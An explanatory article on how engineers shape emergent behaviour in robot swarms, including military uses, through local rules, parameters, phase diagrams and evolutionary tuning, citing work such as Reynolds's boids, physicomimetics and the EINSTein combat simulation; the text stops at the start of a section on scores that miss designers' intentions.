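# Controlling emergent behaviour in military robot swarms through individual rules and parameters

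## What is emergent behaviour in a robot swarm?

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local interactions instead of orders from a central controller. Each robot, real or simulated, is called an agent. Agents follow local rules, which are instructions that need only what an agent senses or receives from nearby. One example is "turn away from a neighbour that comes too close". A local rule usually contains parameters, which are numbers that set when the rule acts and how strongly, such as the distance that counts as too close. When many agents follow such rules at once, the group can form patterns, such as a flock or a ring, that no single agent's rules specify. Engineers call these patterns emergent behaviour.

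Some definitions of "swarm" are broader. *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a working definition that covers any multi-robot system whose robots coordinate to pursue a goal together, including a group under a central controller. In *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, a paper for the Australian Army, Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) reject an official glossary's restriction of swarming to a "large mass" of systems with an "overwhelming effect", since a flock of sheep can swarm as well. The narrower sense of a group that runs on local rules is more useful for questions of control, because an operator has no channel for telling each robot in such a group where to go, as they could under central command.

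### Boids

The standard example comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds, a programmer, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) described a simulation in which each artificial bird, or "boid", steered itself by three rules, which he now calls separation, alignment and cohesion.

Separation turns a boid away from a flockmate that is too close. Alignment makes it match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates, and cohesion steers it towards the middle of that group. Separation depends only on the neighbours' positions, and alignment only on their velocities. Together they prevent collisions. Separation opens a gap between two boids, and alignment tends to preserve it because boids with the same speed and heading do not drift together. Cohesion has little effect deep inside the flock, where a boid has neighbours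 on all sides. At the edge, a boid's neighbours all lie to one side, so cohesion turns it inward.

Boids that started near one another gathered, settled at a steady spacing and soon flew in roughly the same direction at the same speed. Small flocks merged into larger ones. A large flock that met an obstacle could split and pass on both sides of it. The three rules the boids followed did not specify a flock, a shape or a route.

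The flock's motion depends heavily on which boids count as "nearby". In an early version each boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and the members of a widely scattered flock all converged on one point at once. The motion looked like flocking only when each boid reacted to its own surroundings. Reynolds also changed how attraction and repulsion varied with distance. The flock bounced when they behaved like a spring, and moved more smoothly when they weakened with the square of the distance. In both cases, changing the instructions for the individual boid changed how the group moved. He steered the flock in the same way, by giving every boid an extra pull towards a target point that he moved along somewhat ahead of the flock.

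Boids were hard to control even without faulty sensors or broken radios. Reynolds complained in 1987 of flocks that did not move as he intended when deadlines were close. He later said in an interview for Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics* that the model had about ten parameters, which interacted nonlinearly (their effects did not simply add up), so adjusting one always meant adjusting others. He needed many trials to get the motion he wanted.

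### Does emergence depend on the observer?

Reynolds found the motion of his flocks a pleasant surprise. Forty years later it surprises few people in the field, and researchers disagree about whether it still counts as emergent. Some consider emergence a property of the system, while others think it depends on what an observer knows about the system.

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue for the observer. They imagine six agents, evenly spaced, moving round a circle at constant speed. An outsider sees only the positions over time, and at least four mechanisms could produce exactly the same tracks:

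- The six "agents" are parts of one rigid object, like the figures on a merry-go-round. Nothing emerges.
- The agents are separate but do not react to one another. A current carries them, or they follow preset paths. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
- Each agent has a sensor that registers only whether another agent is in view ahead. It turns one way if so and the other way if not, and under the right conditions a circle results. This is weak emergence, in which the pattern arises from feedback between agents.
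- Each agent runs a controller that its designer wrote in order to form a circle round a target and keep the spacing even. This is weak emergence as well, but Vega and Nowzari do not accept the group as a swarm, because the instructions of each agent already contain the circle.

An observer who guesses wrongly about the mechanism will misclassify the system, and two observers with different knowledge can disagree about the same six agents at the same moment. Vega and Nowzari report two opposing positions. A. J. Ryan ties emergence only to how much of the system the observer considers and in how much detail. Kopetz and colleagues define a property as emergent if it is new in relation to the parts, regardless of what the observer knows or whether it surprises anyone.

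Vega and Nowzari's formal definitions give their opponents some support. They distinguish nominal from weak emergence by whether an agent's motion depends on the states of the other agents. Whether it does is a fact about the machines, even if no observer knows it. Knowledge changes what the observer concludes, but this is a weaker claim than the one Vega and Nowzari set out to defend.

Different mechanisms can produce the same group pattern, so an observer cannot tell from a film of a swarm which rules the agents follow or how the group will respond to a disturbance. If emergent behaviour is defined as a pattern absent from every agent's rules, identifying it requires examining those rules. The flocking of boids is still emergent by this definition, even though it has become familiar.

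### Three ways to coordinate many robots

A central computer can also make many robots work together by giving each one its own instructions, and this is often easier than using local rules. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, point out that central behaviours are much easier to design and combine. Engineers already use them for jobs that nobody yet knows how to do with many robots on local rules alone, such as planning a fleet's routes as conditions change. If a robot fails, the central computer can give its work to another, provided the software allows this. A robot that loses its link to the computer receives no more instructions, and if the computer itself fails, all the robots stop receiving them at once.

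A second arrangement is a leader with followers. One robot has the plan, and the rest keep their positions relative to it or take tasks from it. Fewer robots then need a connection to the human operator, but the swarm still depends on one machine. According to *Decentralized Collision-Free Control of Multiple Robots in 2D and 3D Spaces* (2017), the whole system stops working if the leader breaks, and the robots must stay within communication range of one another. In larger groups, the leader reaches most of the others through relays. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) covers a hierarchy in which the leader communicates directly only with the robots one level below it, so an intermittent fault in one link can affect robots further down the chain. It proposes that the robots use local information to build backup paths to the leader, which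 they use for as long as the fault lasts. Reynolds noted that a flock following one designated leader cannot split around an obstacle.

The leader can be replaceable. Zhu and colleagues built a system in which robots arrange themselves into a temporary hierarchy under a single "brain" robot. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over its position and goals. They demonstrated the system with wheeled robots and small quadrotors in a laboratory, and with up to 250 robots in simulation.

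When a swarm uses only local rules, no robot has a special role. If a robot fails, its neighbours have one fewer agent to react to, and if a link fails, one source of information is lost, but the other robots continue with the same rules. However, Zhu and colleagues, who are arguing for their own hybrid approach, report that even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to obtain one new behaviour, and that fully self-organised swarms can take undesirably long to finish a task or converge on a decision.

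Direct comparisons between these arrangements are scarce. In *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds of control in simulation. Eight ground robots had to visit every part of a four-by-four-metre arena scattered with small obstacles. Under the most centralised control, a drone that could see the whole arena kept each robot on a pre-planned path. Under the most decentralised, the robots drove straight ahead, turned in a random direction at walls and exchanged no messages. The three more centralised methods covered between 99.9 and 100 per cent of the arena on average, while the two decentralised ones covered about 92 per cent and took roughly twice as long.

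Jamshidpey and colleagues then stopped some of the ground robots partway through. With four of the eight stopped, the decentralised groups finished with about 80 per cent coverage and the others with about 60 per cent. But the decentralised runs lasted up to three times as long, and at equal elapsed times their advantage disappeared.

This is evidence against the common assumption that local rules cope better with failures, but it is limited. The experiment did not include the loss of a supervising drone, which is the failure that central control handles worst. The decentralised robots were also fairly crude, and even those that received warnings from hovering drones to leave a crowded area moved at random the rest of the time. The centralised groups were limited too, because they could not replan their sweep after losing members. The results suggest that the case for local rules depends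 more on how swarms cope with losing a supervising drone than on how they cope with losing ordinary robots.

That case appeals to armed forces, which have to plan for large numbers, losses and bad communications. Hepworth and colleagues describe the main attraction as mass, meaning that a few people can command many machines and a small force can do more. Nobody can steer hundreds of robots one at a time, and UNIDIR judges direct control of individual units to be counterproductive and most likely impossible. A force that expects to lose robots also has reason to prefer a swarm that does not depend on any one of them, and robots that need data only from their neighbours can continue when the link to headquarters is down. Hepworth and colleagues add that each machine can be simple and cheap if the group supplies the coordination. But they also report that defence requirements have pushed research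 towards more complex agents since the mid-2000s and that some modern swarms include elements of central coordination, both of which weaken this argument.

### Steering without a centre

Without a central controller, designers can influence the group only indirectly, by changing the rules each agent follows or the parameters that tune those rules. They cannot order the group to form a ring, for example, because no agent's instructions include forming a ring. Instead, they have to find rules and parameter values that produce one.

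Outside influence on a swarm still depends on each robot's local rules. UNIDIR mentions that limits on the time and area of an operation can affect a swarm indirectly, through its interaction with its environment, and Vega and Nowzari see promise in guiding a swarm from outside, as a sheepdog guides a herd. Sheep already respond to dogs and fences, but an engineer has to write and tune the local rule that makes a robot respond.

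Relying on emergence has clear benefits. Each agent's program can be short, which leaves less room for error and makes the agent easier to test. The group keeps working, though less well, after it loses members, and it can adjust to changed surroundings without new instructions. It can operate without supervision in tasks too fast or too complex for a human controller, and its agents compute in parallel. The same rules can also work for groups of very different sizes. Reynolds's simulation lacked this last advantage because one computer compared every boid with every other, so doubling the number of boids quadrupled the work. Separate robots that react only to their surroundings avoid most of that work.

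The drawbacks appear at the level of the group. A designer may be able to predict whether agents will flock but not how the flock will move, and prediction is hardest near the points where the group switches from one kind of behaviour to another. A programmer can check every line of a boid's short program and still have to run the simulation to find out where the flock goes. The wider the gap between simple agents and a complex collective pattern, the harder it is to find suitable rules, and for some patterns there may be no parameter values that work. A swarm may also settle on a solution too slowly for an urgent task. More agents, or more capable ones, sometimes help, but they can also add to the computing time. Engineers can let software search for good parameters or let the agents adjust their own while they operate, but self-adjustment makes each agent more complicated and the group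 even less predictable.

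## What can be changed in each robot?

Designers can change how a robot responds to its neighbours' headings, to their distance, to marks in a shared map, and to several such influences at once. Researchers have built simple models of each, in which a few parameters largely determine the group's behaviour, so they can trace how each parameter affects the group. Most of the results come from simulation, and the physical tests are few and small.

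### Alignment

Boids combine alignment with two other rules, which makes it hard to see what alignment does by itself. In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and four colleagues published a model with nothing but alignment, in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*. All agents move at the same constant speed, and at every time step each one updates its heading:

new heading = mean heading of all agents within distance r + noise

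The agent includes its own direction in the mean. The noise is a random angle between −η/2 and +η/2, with a new value for each agent at each step, so η (eta) sets how large the errors can be. The agent then moves one step in its new direction.

Suppose an agent heading 0 degrees has three neighbours within r, heading 20, 40 and 340 degrees. Ordinary averaging gives 100 degrees, which is far from all four headings, because 340 degrees is only 20 degrees to the other side of zero. The model therefore treats each heading as an arrow of length one and averages the arrows. The cosines of the four headings average 0.911 and the sines 0.161, and an arrow with those components points to 10 degrees. If the noise in this step is −15 degrees, the agent's new heading is 355 degrees.

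The length of the average arrow is also useful. Here it is the square root of 0.911² + 0.161², or about 0.93. If all four agents had the same heading it would be 1, and if their headings cancelled out it would be 0. The same calculation over every agent in the group gives the model's order parameter, a single number that measures how organised the group is:

order = length of the sum of all velocities ÷ (number of agents × speed)

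Local order and group order can differ widely. Two equal flocks flying in opposite directions each have an order of 1, but together they have an order of 0.

With a larger r, each agent averages over more neighbours, so their random errors cancel out better and a turn reaches more agents in one step. The group moves from disorder to order as the noise falls or the agents become denser. On a real robot, part of the noise comes from the compass and other sensors. A designer can add noise in software but cannot reduce it below the level the hardware produces.

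Instead of ignoring every robot beyond a sharp cut-off at r, a robot can give less weight to those farther away. *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jond, 2025) describes the Cucker-Smale model for comparison. In this model, each agent adjusts its velocity towards those of all the others, with a weight that falls with distance. One parameter sets how fast the weight falls. At zero, distance makes no difference, and at high values only close agents have much effect. Jond points out that neither this model nor the one with the cut-off prevents collisions. Perfectly aligned agents can still occupy the same position, so a robot swarm also needs a rule for distance.

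### Spacing

Spears, Spears and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, control distance with a method they call physicomimetics, or artificial physics. Each agent treats its neighbours as particles that push or pull on it. It measures their distance and bearing, calculates the forces, adds them up and moves accordingly. The forces exist only in the software. If every agent has a mass of one, the force between two agents at distance d is

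F = G / d^p, up to a maximum of Fmax

The force pushes agents apart if they are closer than a chosen distance R, and pulls them together if they are between R and 1.5R apart. Beyond 1.5R, no force acts between them. R sets the spacing, G sets the strength of the force, and p sets how quickly it weakens with distance. Friction slows the agents down so that they can come to rest.

In the standard setting, R is 50, G is 1,200, p is 2 and Fmax is 1. A neighbour closer than about 35 units pushes with the maximum force of 1. The push weakens to 0.48 at a distance of 50, where it turns into a pull of the same size. The pull weakens to 0.21 at a distance of 75 and is zero beyond that.

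This rule produces a hexagonal grid, although it doesn't specify angles or the number of neighbours. Six points fit around a central point with each at distance R from the centre and from the adjacent points, so agents that settle at distance R from their neighbours tend to form this pattern. Spears and colleagues started 200 simulated agents in a tight cluster, and after 1,000 time steps they had formed a recognisable hexagonal grid with a flaw near the middle. Over 40 runs, different parts of the grid were misaligned with one another by an average of 5.6 degrees, compared with 15 degrees for a random arrangement.

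The simulated agents have no size, so several can share a place, and each point of the grid held about 2.5 agents on average. When Spears and colleagues then slowly lowered G, the clusters hardly changed until G reached about 700, and by 600 every agent was on its own. The researchers had expected the clusters to shrink steadily as G fell. They compare the clustered formation to a solid and the unclustered one to a liquid.

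They could predict where the change would come. Two agents that share the centre of a hexagon push each other apart with the maximum force, Fmax, because they are so close. The agents round the edge hold them in. If one of the two starts to slip out between two outer agents, those two push it back and the two on the opposite side pull it back. Each of the four acts with a force of G/R^p at an angle of 30 degrees to the line of escape, so together they contribute 2√3 × G/R^p. The other two outer agents lie at right angles to that line and contribute nothing. The cluster breaks up when the outward push equals the force that holds it:

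G at the change = Fmax × R^p / (2√3)

The formula gives 722 for the standard setting, and in simulation the clusters broke up at 687 on average. Spears and colleagues repeated the test with other values of R, p and Fmax, for which the formula gave results from 36 to 289,000. The observed values were within 6 per cent of the predictions. The formula does not include the number of agents, since each agent reacts only to those nearby.

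A designer can therefore choose between the two states before running anything. Spears and colleagues recommend a G of about 0.9 times the critical value for a formation of single agents and about 1.8 times for a clustered one. A still higher G makes the formation smaller. When they doubled G from 1,200 to 2,400, the number of clusters fell from 29 to 16, and at 4,800 it was 7. Increasing G above 5,625 has no effect, because the force is already at its maximum over the whole sensing range.

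The two states also move differently. In simulations with obstacles, the liquid group flowed round them and kept no particular shape. The solid group tried to keep its formation by rotating as a whole to get past, or by stretching and closing up again. Sometimes it broke apart and re-formed, which risked losing some agents for good. The liquid group was generally better at following a slowly moving goal. Spears and colleagues suggest that a group could lower G to pass obstacles and raise it again afterwards.

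For a simulated surveillance task, Spears and colleagues made the swarm behave like a gas. Changing G alone was not enough, so they also removed the attraction between agents and almost all the friction. The agents repelled one another and the boundary of the area, and kept moving through the whole space. When some disappeared, the rest still covered the area, though more thinly.

A physical test used seven small robots built from inexpensive kits, with a desired spacing of 23 inches. The robots formed a hexagon with one robot in the centre all ten times, and their final spacing was between 20.5 and 26 inches. In a second test, they formed the hexagon and then moved about a foot towards a window. Each robot needed about 22 seconds to look around before every move. G was set to 270, well above the critical value of about 153 calculated from the formula, but there was only one robot at each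 point of the hexagon. The experiment supports the spacing rule on real machines, but it did not test the change from solid to liquid, which depends on several agents sharing one place. Ground robots cannot do that.

### Marks in a shared map

Ants coordinate partly through chemical trails that other ants follow or avoid. Digital pheromones are a software version of such trails. The robots share a map divided into cells, and each cell holds a number for the strength of the mark there. An agent adds to the cell it is in, reads the cells around it, and moves towards higher or lower values depending on its rule. Three parameters control the marks:

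- The deposit is the amount an agent adds. A larger deposit makes one visit or one discovery count for more.
- Evaporation removes a fixed share of every mark at each time step, so old information disappears unless agents renew it.
- Spread passes part of a mark to the neighbouring cells, so that agents further away can detect it and tell which direction it came from.

Evaporation determines how long past deposits influence the group. Suppose an agent adds one unit to a cell at every step, the cell keeps 90 per cent of what it had, and nothing spreads between cells. The mark grows towards 10 units, where the loss equals the deposit. If the deposits stop, the mark halves in about seven steps. If the cell keeps only 50 per cent, the mark never exceeds 2 units and halves in one step once the deposits stop.

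Agents searching an area can leave repellent marks that keep them away from places they have just visited. If the marks evaporate slowly, agents cover new ground well but take longer to revisit old ground. A mark of 10 units that loses 10 per cent per step takes 22 steps to fall below 1 unit. Faster evaporation brings agents back sooner, but if it is too fast they search the same ground repeatedly.

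Spread and evaporation determine how far a mark reaches. In the standard equation for a substance that spreads and decays, the reach grows with the square root of the ratio of the spreading rate to the decay rate, so quadrupling the spreading rate only doubles the reach. Too much spread also flattens the differences between cells, so nearby agents can no longer tell which way to go.

Marks on a shared map let robots influence one another without being in the same place at the same time, which alignment and spacing rules cannot do. However, if one computer stores the map, the swarm depends on that computer even though every robot follows a local rule. If each robot keeps its own copy, lost messages make the copies differ, and two robots in the same cell may respond to different marks.

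Sauter, Matthews, Parunak and Brueckner tested the method for surveillance and tracking in *Performance of Digital Pheromones for Swarming Vehicle Control* (2005). They ran it in simulation and demonstrated it on physical vehicles. The demonstration is evidence that the method can run outside a simulator, but researchers would need repeated runs that change only one rate at a time to find out what each rate contributes on real vehicles.

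### Weights on competing drives

An agent often has reasons to move in different directions, such as staying near its group, keeping away from a hazard and reaching a goal. A designer can give each of these aims a weight and let the agent choose the move with the best total. Two American combat simulations, ISAAC and EINSTein, use this method to represent soldiers and vehicles.

*EINSTein Goes to War* (Fredlake and Wang, 2008) traces ISAAC (Irreducible Semi-Autonomous Adaptive Combat) and EINSTein (Enhanced ISAAC Neural Simulation Toolkit) to the US Marine Corps. After Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper took over its Combat Development Command in 1995, he asked Andrew Ilachinski, of the research organisation CNA, to study whether complexity theory was relevant to land combat. Ilachinski wrote ISAAC, then extended it into EINSTein.

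In Ilachinski's combat simulations, red and blue agents move on a grid, and each has a "personality", a set of weights for moving towards or away from other agents and the two sides' flags. One of these simulations, ISAAC, uses six weights: for healthy and injured agents on the agent's own side, for healthy and injured agents on the other side, and for each flag. At every step, the agent calculates a penalty for each possible move and takes the move with the lowest one. Many older combat models instead rely on equations from the First World War, in which each side loses strength at a rate proportional to the size of the other. Ilachinski objects in *EINSTein* that these equations include neither the positions of the forces nor the decisions of individuals.

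A simplified example shows how such weights affect an agent's movement. Suppose an agent scores each square as 2 × its distance from a teammate, minus w × its distance from a hazard, and moves to the square with the lower score. Square A is 3 units from the teammate and 4 from the hazard. Square B is 5 from the teammate and 8 from the hazard. If w is 0.9, A scores 2.4 and B scores 2.8, so the agent moves to A. If w is 1.1, A scores 1.6 and B scores 1.2, so it moves to B.

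This agent makes the same move for any w below 1 and switches only at 1, so raising w from 0.2 to 0.8 would not change its choice. Other agents are at other distances and switch at other values, which is one reason a weight's effect on a whole group is hard to predict. Doubling both weights has no effect, because the choice depends only on their ratio.

EINSTein allows up to ten squads per side, each with its own personality, and an injured agent can have different weights from a healthy one. A user can pause a run, change any agent's parameters and continue. The program also includes local and global commanders, so it can represent more than local control.

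Ilachinski calls EINSTein a "toy model" for exploring how group patterns arise from individual behaviour, without detailed models of particular weapons. Fredlake and Wang judge it an efficient and effective tool for studying small-unit combat, but they also worked at CNA, so this is the organisation's assessment of its own software. Neither program controlled robots in the work they describe. The method of weighting drives can also be used in robots, but the outcome of a simulated battle is not evidence of how a robot swarm would perform.

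### How few parameters are enough?

Jond's 2025 model combines spacing and alignment, and changing very few parameters produces several group behaviours. Each agent adds up two kinds of influence on its velocity from the neighbours within its sensing radius. The first pulls it towards neighbours that are too far away and pushes it away from those that are too close. The second reduces large differences in velocity and increases small ones.

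Two parameters set where these influences change direction. The spatial offset, multiplied by the number of neighbours, gives the distance at which push and pull balance. The kinetic offset, divided by the number of neighbours, gives the difference in velocity that an agent accepts. A low kinetic offset makes agents match their neighbours closely, and a high one keeps them moving in different directions.

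Jond simulated the model with a spatial offset of 1 and a sensing radius of 10 metres. With a kinetic offset of 3, fifteen agents flocked in a common direction. With a kinetic offset of 12, fifteen agents stayed together but moved in all directions, which Jond calls swarming. With a kinetic offset of 6, five agents formed a vortex, circling a common centre. Vortices appeared consistently only in groups of fewer than ten, so the pattern depends on group size as well as the kinetic offset. Groups of more than ten shifted from flocking to swarming at kinetic offsets between 10 and 15. If the offset was too high, the group broke up.

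The count of two parameters is also a little low, since the model has a sensing radius, a maximum speed and two exponents that set how steeply the influences change. Raising one of these exponents from 1 to 5 turned the five-agent vortex into disordered swarming.

The balance distance depends on the number of neighbours, so the same spatial offset produces different spacing in sparse and dense groups. At an offset of 1, an agent with five neighbours aims for a distance of 5 metres. With fourteen neighbours it aims for 14 metres, which is further than it can sense, so it moves away from every neighbour it detects until some are out of range. Jond presents this as an advantage because it gives crowded agents more room. However, a designer cannot set the spacing without knowing roughly how many neighbours each robot will have.

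Jond's diagrams of the patterns show one run per setting because repeated trials gave consistent results. The simulated agents had no sensor noise or communication delay, and Jond names both as problems for real use.

### Changing a parameter or replacing a rule

A parameter change alters a number in an agent's existing rule, while a rule change alters what the agent senses or how it calculates its response. In the Vicsek model, widening the interaction radius r is a parameter change, and adding a push away from close neighbours is a rule change. No value of r or of the noise could replace that push, because the original rule does not depend on how close a neighbour is within the radius.

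The boundary between a rule and a parameter depends partly on how the designer wrote the rule. Reynolds changed how force varied with distance in boids by rewriting the instructions. In physicomimetics, a designer can make the same kind of change by setting a new value of p, from −5 to 5. When p is 2, the force weakens with the square of the distance; when p is 0, it is constant; and when p is −1, it grows in proportion to the distance. In EINSTein, changing a parameter's sign turns attraction into repulsion. A general formula lets a designer produce more behaviours without new software, but it also creates more settings to test, including harmful ones.

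The distinction between parameters and rules still matters in practice. A new parameter value is one number, which a robot can check against fixed limits before accepting it. A new rule needs new software and sometimes a new sensor, and results from tests of the old rule may no longer apply.

A parameter's effect also depends on the rules it is used with. In the formation task, a high G gathers agents into clusters. Spears and colleagues used the same constant in a simulated patrol, where walls attracted the agents to a corridor and the agents repelled one another. There, a high G spread the agents evenly along the corridor, while a low G let them collect at the corners, which have the longest lines of sight.

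Letting agents adjust their own parameters also changes their rules, because each agent needs an instruction for making the adjustment. In an extended version of Jond's model, both offsets depend on the remaining energy of the agent and its neighbours. Twenty simulated agents started with high offsets and swarmed. As their energy ran down, the offsets fell and the agents switched to flocking, which used less energy. Jond set upper and lower limits on both offsets to keep the group together.

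Rules and parameters alone may not determine what a group does. Medeiros and Feudel (2024), in *Local control for the collective dynamics of self-propelled particles*, simulated agents that attract one another at long range and repel at short range. With the same rule and settings, some groups circled a common centre and others travelled in a straight line, depending on their starting positions and velocities. A single sudden push to one agent could switch a group from one behaviour to the other. A smaller share of pushes worked in larger groups, and in circling groups of 16 it was the smallest share the study could detect. A setting that produced the right behaviour in one trial may therefore produce a different one if the robots start differently.

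### Identical and mixed agents

In most of these models every agent has the same rule and parameter values, but a designer can also mix different kinds of agent. Spears and colleagues did this to form a grid of squares, which is harder to form than one of hexagons. The difficulty arises because a square's diagonal is longer than its side, and an agent that senses only distances cannot determine whether a neighbour should be at the end of a side or of a diagonal.

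To form squares, they gave half the agents the label "spin up" and the other half "spin down". Agents with different labels settle at distance R, and agents with the same label at about 1.4R, the length of the square's diagonal. The labels then alternate along the sides of the squares. If the agents ignore the labels, the same group rearranges itself into hexagons. The only additional thing an agent has to sense is its neighbour's label.

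The squares were good locally, but the grid as a whole often split into sections that did not line up. The average error was 12.8 degrees, out of a possible 45. Spears and colleagues then added a rule that lets an agent switch its label, with a small probability, when another agent is very close to it. An agent that switches no longer fits its position and moves to another, which may be a gap in the grid. The average error fell to 4.9 degrees.

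A mixed group has an additional setting, the proportion of each type, which losses can change during an operation. If most of the agents lost from a square grid had the same label, the remaining proportions would be wrong for the pattern. The switching rule can correct some of this, but only where agents are crowded enough to trigger it. The squads in EINSTein have the same problem with more types. If a squad with a strong drive to stay close to the others loses its members, the group's average personality changes even though no one has altered a weight.

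## How do engineers find the right rules and settings?

Designers usually know what they want the group to do and have to work out which rules and parameter values will produce it. Engineers call this the inverse problem. The forward problem is to predict the group's behaviour from known rules. In *Evolutionary Inversion of Swarm Emergence Using Disjunctive Combs Control*, Ewert, Jepson and colleagues consider the inverse problem harder.

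Even the forward problem, predicting a group's behaviour from known individual rules, can be hard to solve by intuition. *Agent-Based Modeling for Testing and Designing Novel Decentralized Command and Control System* (Bonabeau, Hunt and Gaudiano, 2003) describes a game for 10 to 40 people. Each player picks two others, A and B, and moves so that A is always between the player and B. The players mill about the whole room. If each player instead tries to stand between A and B, the group collapses into a tight knot almost at once. A simulation predicts both results when given the rules, but a designer who wants a tight knot must first find a rule that produces one.

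Trying every possibility is rarely practical. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, tuned a flocking model with 11 parameters. Trying only five values of each would produce 5¹¹, or about 49 million, combinations. At 10 seconds per simulation, one computer would need about 15 years to test them all. A thousand computers could finish in about six days, but five values per parameter is a coarse grid, and with ten values they would need almost 32 years. Each combination also needs several runs, because noise and starting positions change the result.

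Tuning one parameter at a time would take only 55 runs for eleven parameters with five values each, but it is unreliable because the parameters in a flock affect one another. For example, the best strength for a push depends on the distance at which it begins, so a value that looks best in one test may be poor after another parameter changes.

### Hand tuning and parameter sweeps

In hand tuning, a designer changes a value, runs the simulation, watches the group and tries again. Reynolds tuned his boids this way. Aviation Today (2003) reported a similar approach at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which had simulated up to six drones and modified successive "generations" of algorithms by trial and error to find the best ones for formation flight. One of the laboratory's contractors, Orbital Research, was developing software to breed such rules automatically.

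A parameter sweep is more systematic. Software varies one or two parameters in regular steps while keeping the others fixed, runs the simulation at each step, and records what the group does. The results form a map, called a phase diagram, that shows where one group behaviour changes to another.

Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Swarm Control*, made such maps for agents like those in Vega and Nowzari's circling example, which turn one way if their single sensor detects another agent ahead and the other way if it does not. Five numbers describe the system: the number of agents, their speed, their turning rate, and the range and angle of the sensor. With different values and starting positions, the same rule produced six group states:

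- a steady circle
- a pulsating circle
- an imperfect ellipse
- a circle that repeatedly collapsed and re-formed
- disorganised movement
- a split into separate groups.

Each map covers only two of the five numbers, so it shows a small part of the possible combinations. The pulsating and collapsing circles did not appear on the maps because they occur only from very specific starting positions, which the sweeps did not include. A designer therefore cannot use a phase diagram to rule out an unwanted behaviour.

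With hand tuning and sweeps, the designer knows what each number does, can change it directly, and can see on the map how close the chosen setting is to a boundary. But software can draw the map only if someone has defined each behaviour in numbers. To measure how circular a group was, Vega and colleagues took the difference between the farthest and nearest agents' distances from the group's centre and divided it by the nearest distance. A perfect circle scores 0, and they counted anything below 0.3 as a circle. They chose the boundaries by looking at examples.

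That measure would also give a perfect score to motionless robots arranged in a ring. The problem did not arise in this study because its agents never stop, but a designer who used the measure to tune robots that can stop might get a motionless ring.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search tests a small fraction of the possible settings and uses the results to choose which ones to test next. Vásárhelyi and colleagues used it to tune a flock of drones that had to stay inside a square area. Two of the 11 parameters set the range and strength of the push between drones, five set how drones match their velocities, and four set how they react to walls and obstacles.

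They chose a method called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. It begins with a spread of values around the middle of each parameter's allowed range. Software draws 100 sets of 11 values from this spread, simulates a flock with each set and gives each flock a score. It then moves the spread towards the sets with the highest scores and draws 100 new sets.

The shape of the spread also changes. If a strong push scores well only with a long range, later sets will tend to have both. This makes the method suitable for parameters that interact.

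Vásárhelyi and colleagues tested 100 sets of settings in each of 150 generations. That is 15,000 simulations, about 0.03 per cent of the 48.8 million in the coarse grid. Each simulation covered ten minutes of flight by 100 drones in an area 250 metres across, with sensor noise and a one-second communication delay. A complete search took two to six days on a university supercomputer. The team repeated the search at least three times for each flying speed and got very similar settings, which suggests that the result did not depend on a lucky start.

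The search compares flocks by a single number, called the fitness. Vásárhelyi and colleagues calculated it by multiplying six scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Speed:** how close the drones' average speed is to the chosen flocking speed.
- **Collisions:** how little time pairs of drones spend within 3 metres of each other, which counts as a collision in the simulation.
- **Walls:** how little the drones stray outside the area or into obstacles.
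- **Isolated drones:** how few drones are out of contact with all the others.
- **Group size:** whether connected groups contain more than a fifth of the flock.
- **Agreement:** how well the drones in each connected group fly in the same direction.

Multiplying the six scores prevents a flock from making up for a complete failure on one measure by doing well on the rest. A flock that scores 1 on five measures and 0 on the sixth has a fitness of 0. Averaging the scores would give it 0.83.

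The best flocks reached a fitness of 0.92 at 4 metres per second, 0.87 at 6 and 0.80 at 8. They had perfect scores for everything except speed and agreement, which fall whenever a flock has to turn at a wall. But these were the best single runs among thousands, and luck helps produce a top score. When Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated the winning settings another 100 times at each speed, average fitness was 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73, and some drones collided.

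The collisions show how a reasonable score can differ from what its designers want. No collision is acceptable in a real flock, but if one pair among the 100 drones spends one second within 3 metres of each other during the ten minutes, the collision score falls only from 1 to about 0.98. A dense flock can gain more than that, because drones that are close together stay in contact and agree better on direction. The search therefore favoured flocks with little spare distance between drones.

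A much harsher penalty would have prevented the software from identifying slightly better settings early in a search, when almost every flock has collisions and would therefore score close to zero. To get round this, Vásárhelyi and colleagues say designers can run the search with a larger collision distance or a longer communication delay, so that the winning flocks keep further apart, or they can increase the push by hand afterwards.

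The researchers adjusted the settings by hand for outdoor flights with 30 quadcopters. They strengthened the push between drones, which made the flock sparser, and the matching of velocities, which reduced oscillation but made the flock more sluggish. They also made the drones react to walls from further away. The drones flew at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second without colliding, in flights of 10 to 15 minutes. The flights are good evidence for combining evolutionary search with expert adjustment, but they did not test the unadjusted settings from the search.

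In simulation, the new model also aligned the drones' directions much better than the group's earlier one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it averaged 0.92 in ten runs, compared with 0.63 for the old model. However, the researchers had changed the velocity-matching rule as well as tuning it, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the search.

A human can read the result of this kind of evolutionary search because it consists of 11 numbers with known meanings. Vásárhelyi and colleagues had expected a strong push at short range to work best, but the search produced a gentler push that began further away. They also published the range in which each parameter worked well, which gives an operator some guidance for later changes.

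Those ranges apply to one kind of drone under particular conditions. To simulate flocks flying at 16 and 32 metres per second, the researchers had to increase the communication range, enlarge the area and repeat the search. They warn that applying the model safely to other vehicles takes substantial experience as well as a new search.

### When the score misses the intention

Ewert and colleagues gave their simulated agents a goal but did not specify how to reach it. In one of their games, predators chase prey round a square and kill any they touch. The predators' rules stay fixed while software evolves the prey's rules. The score is the number of living prey at each time step, summed over 2,000 steps.

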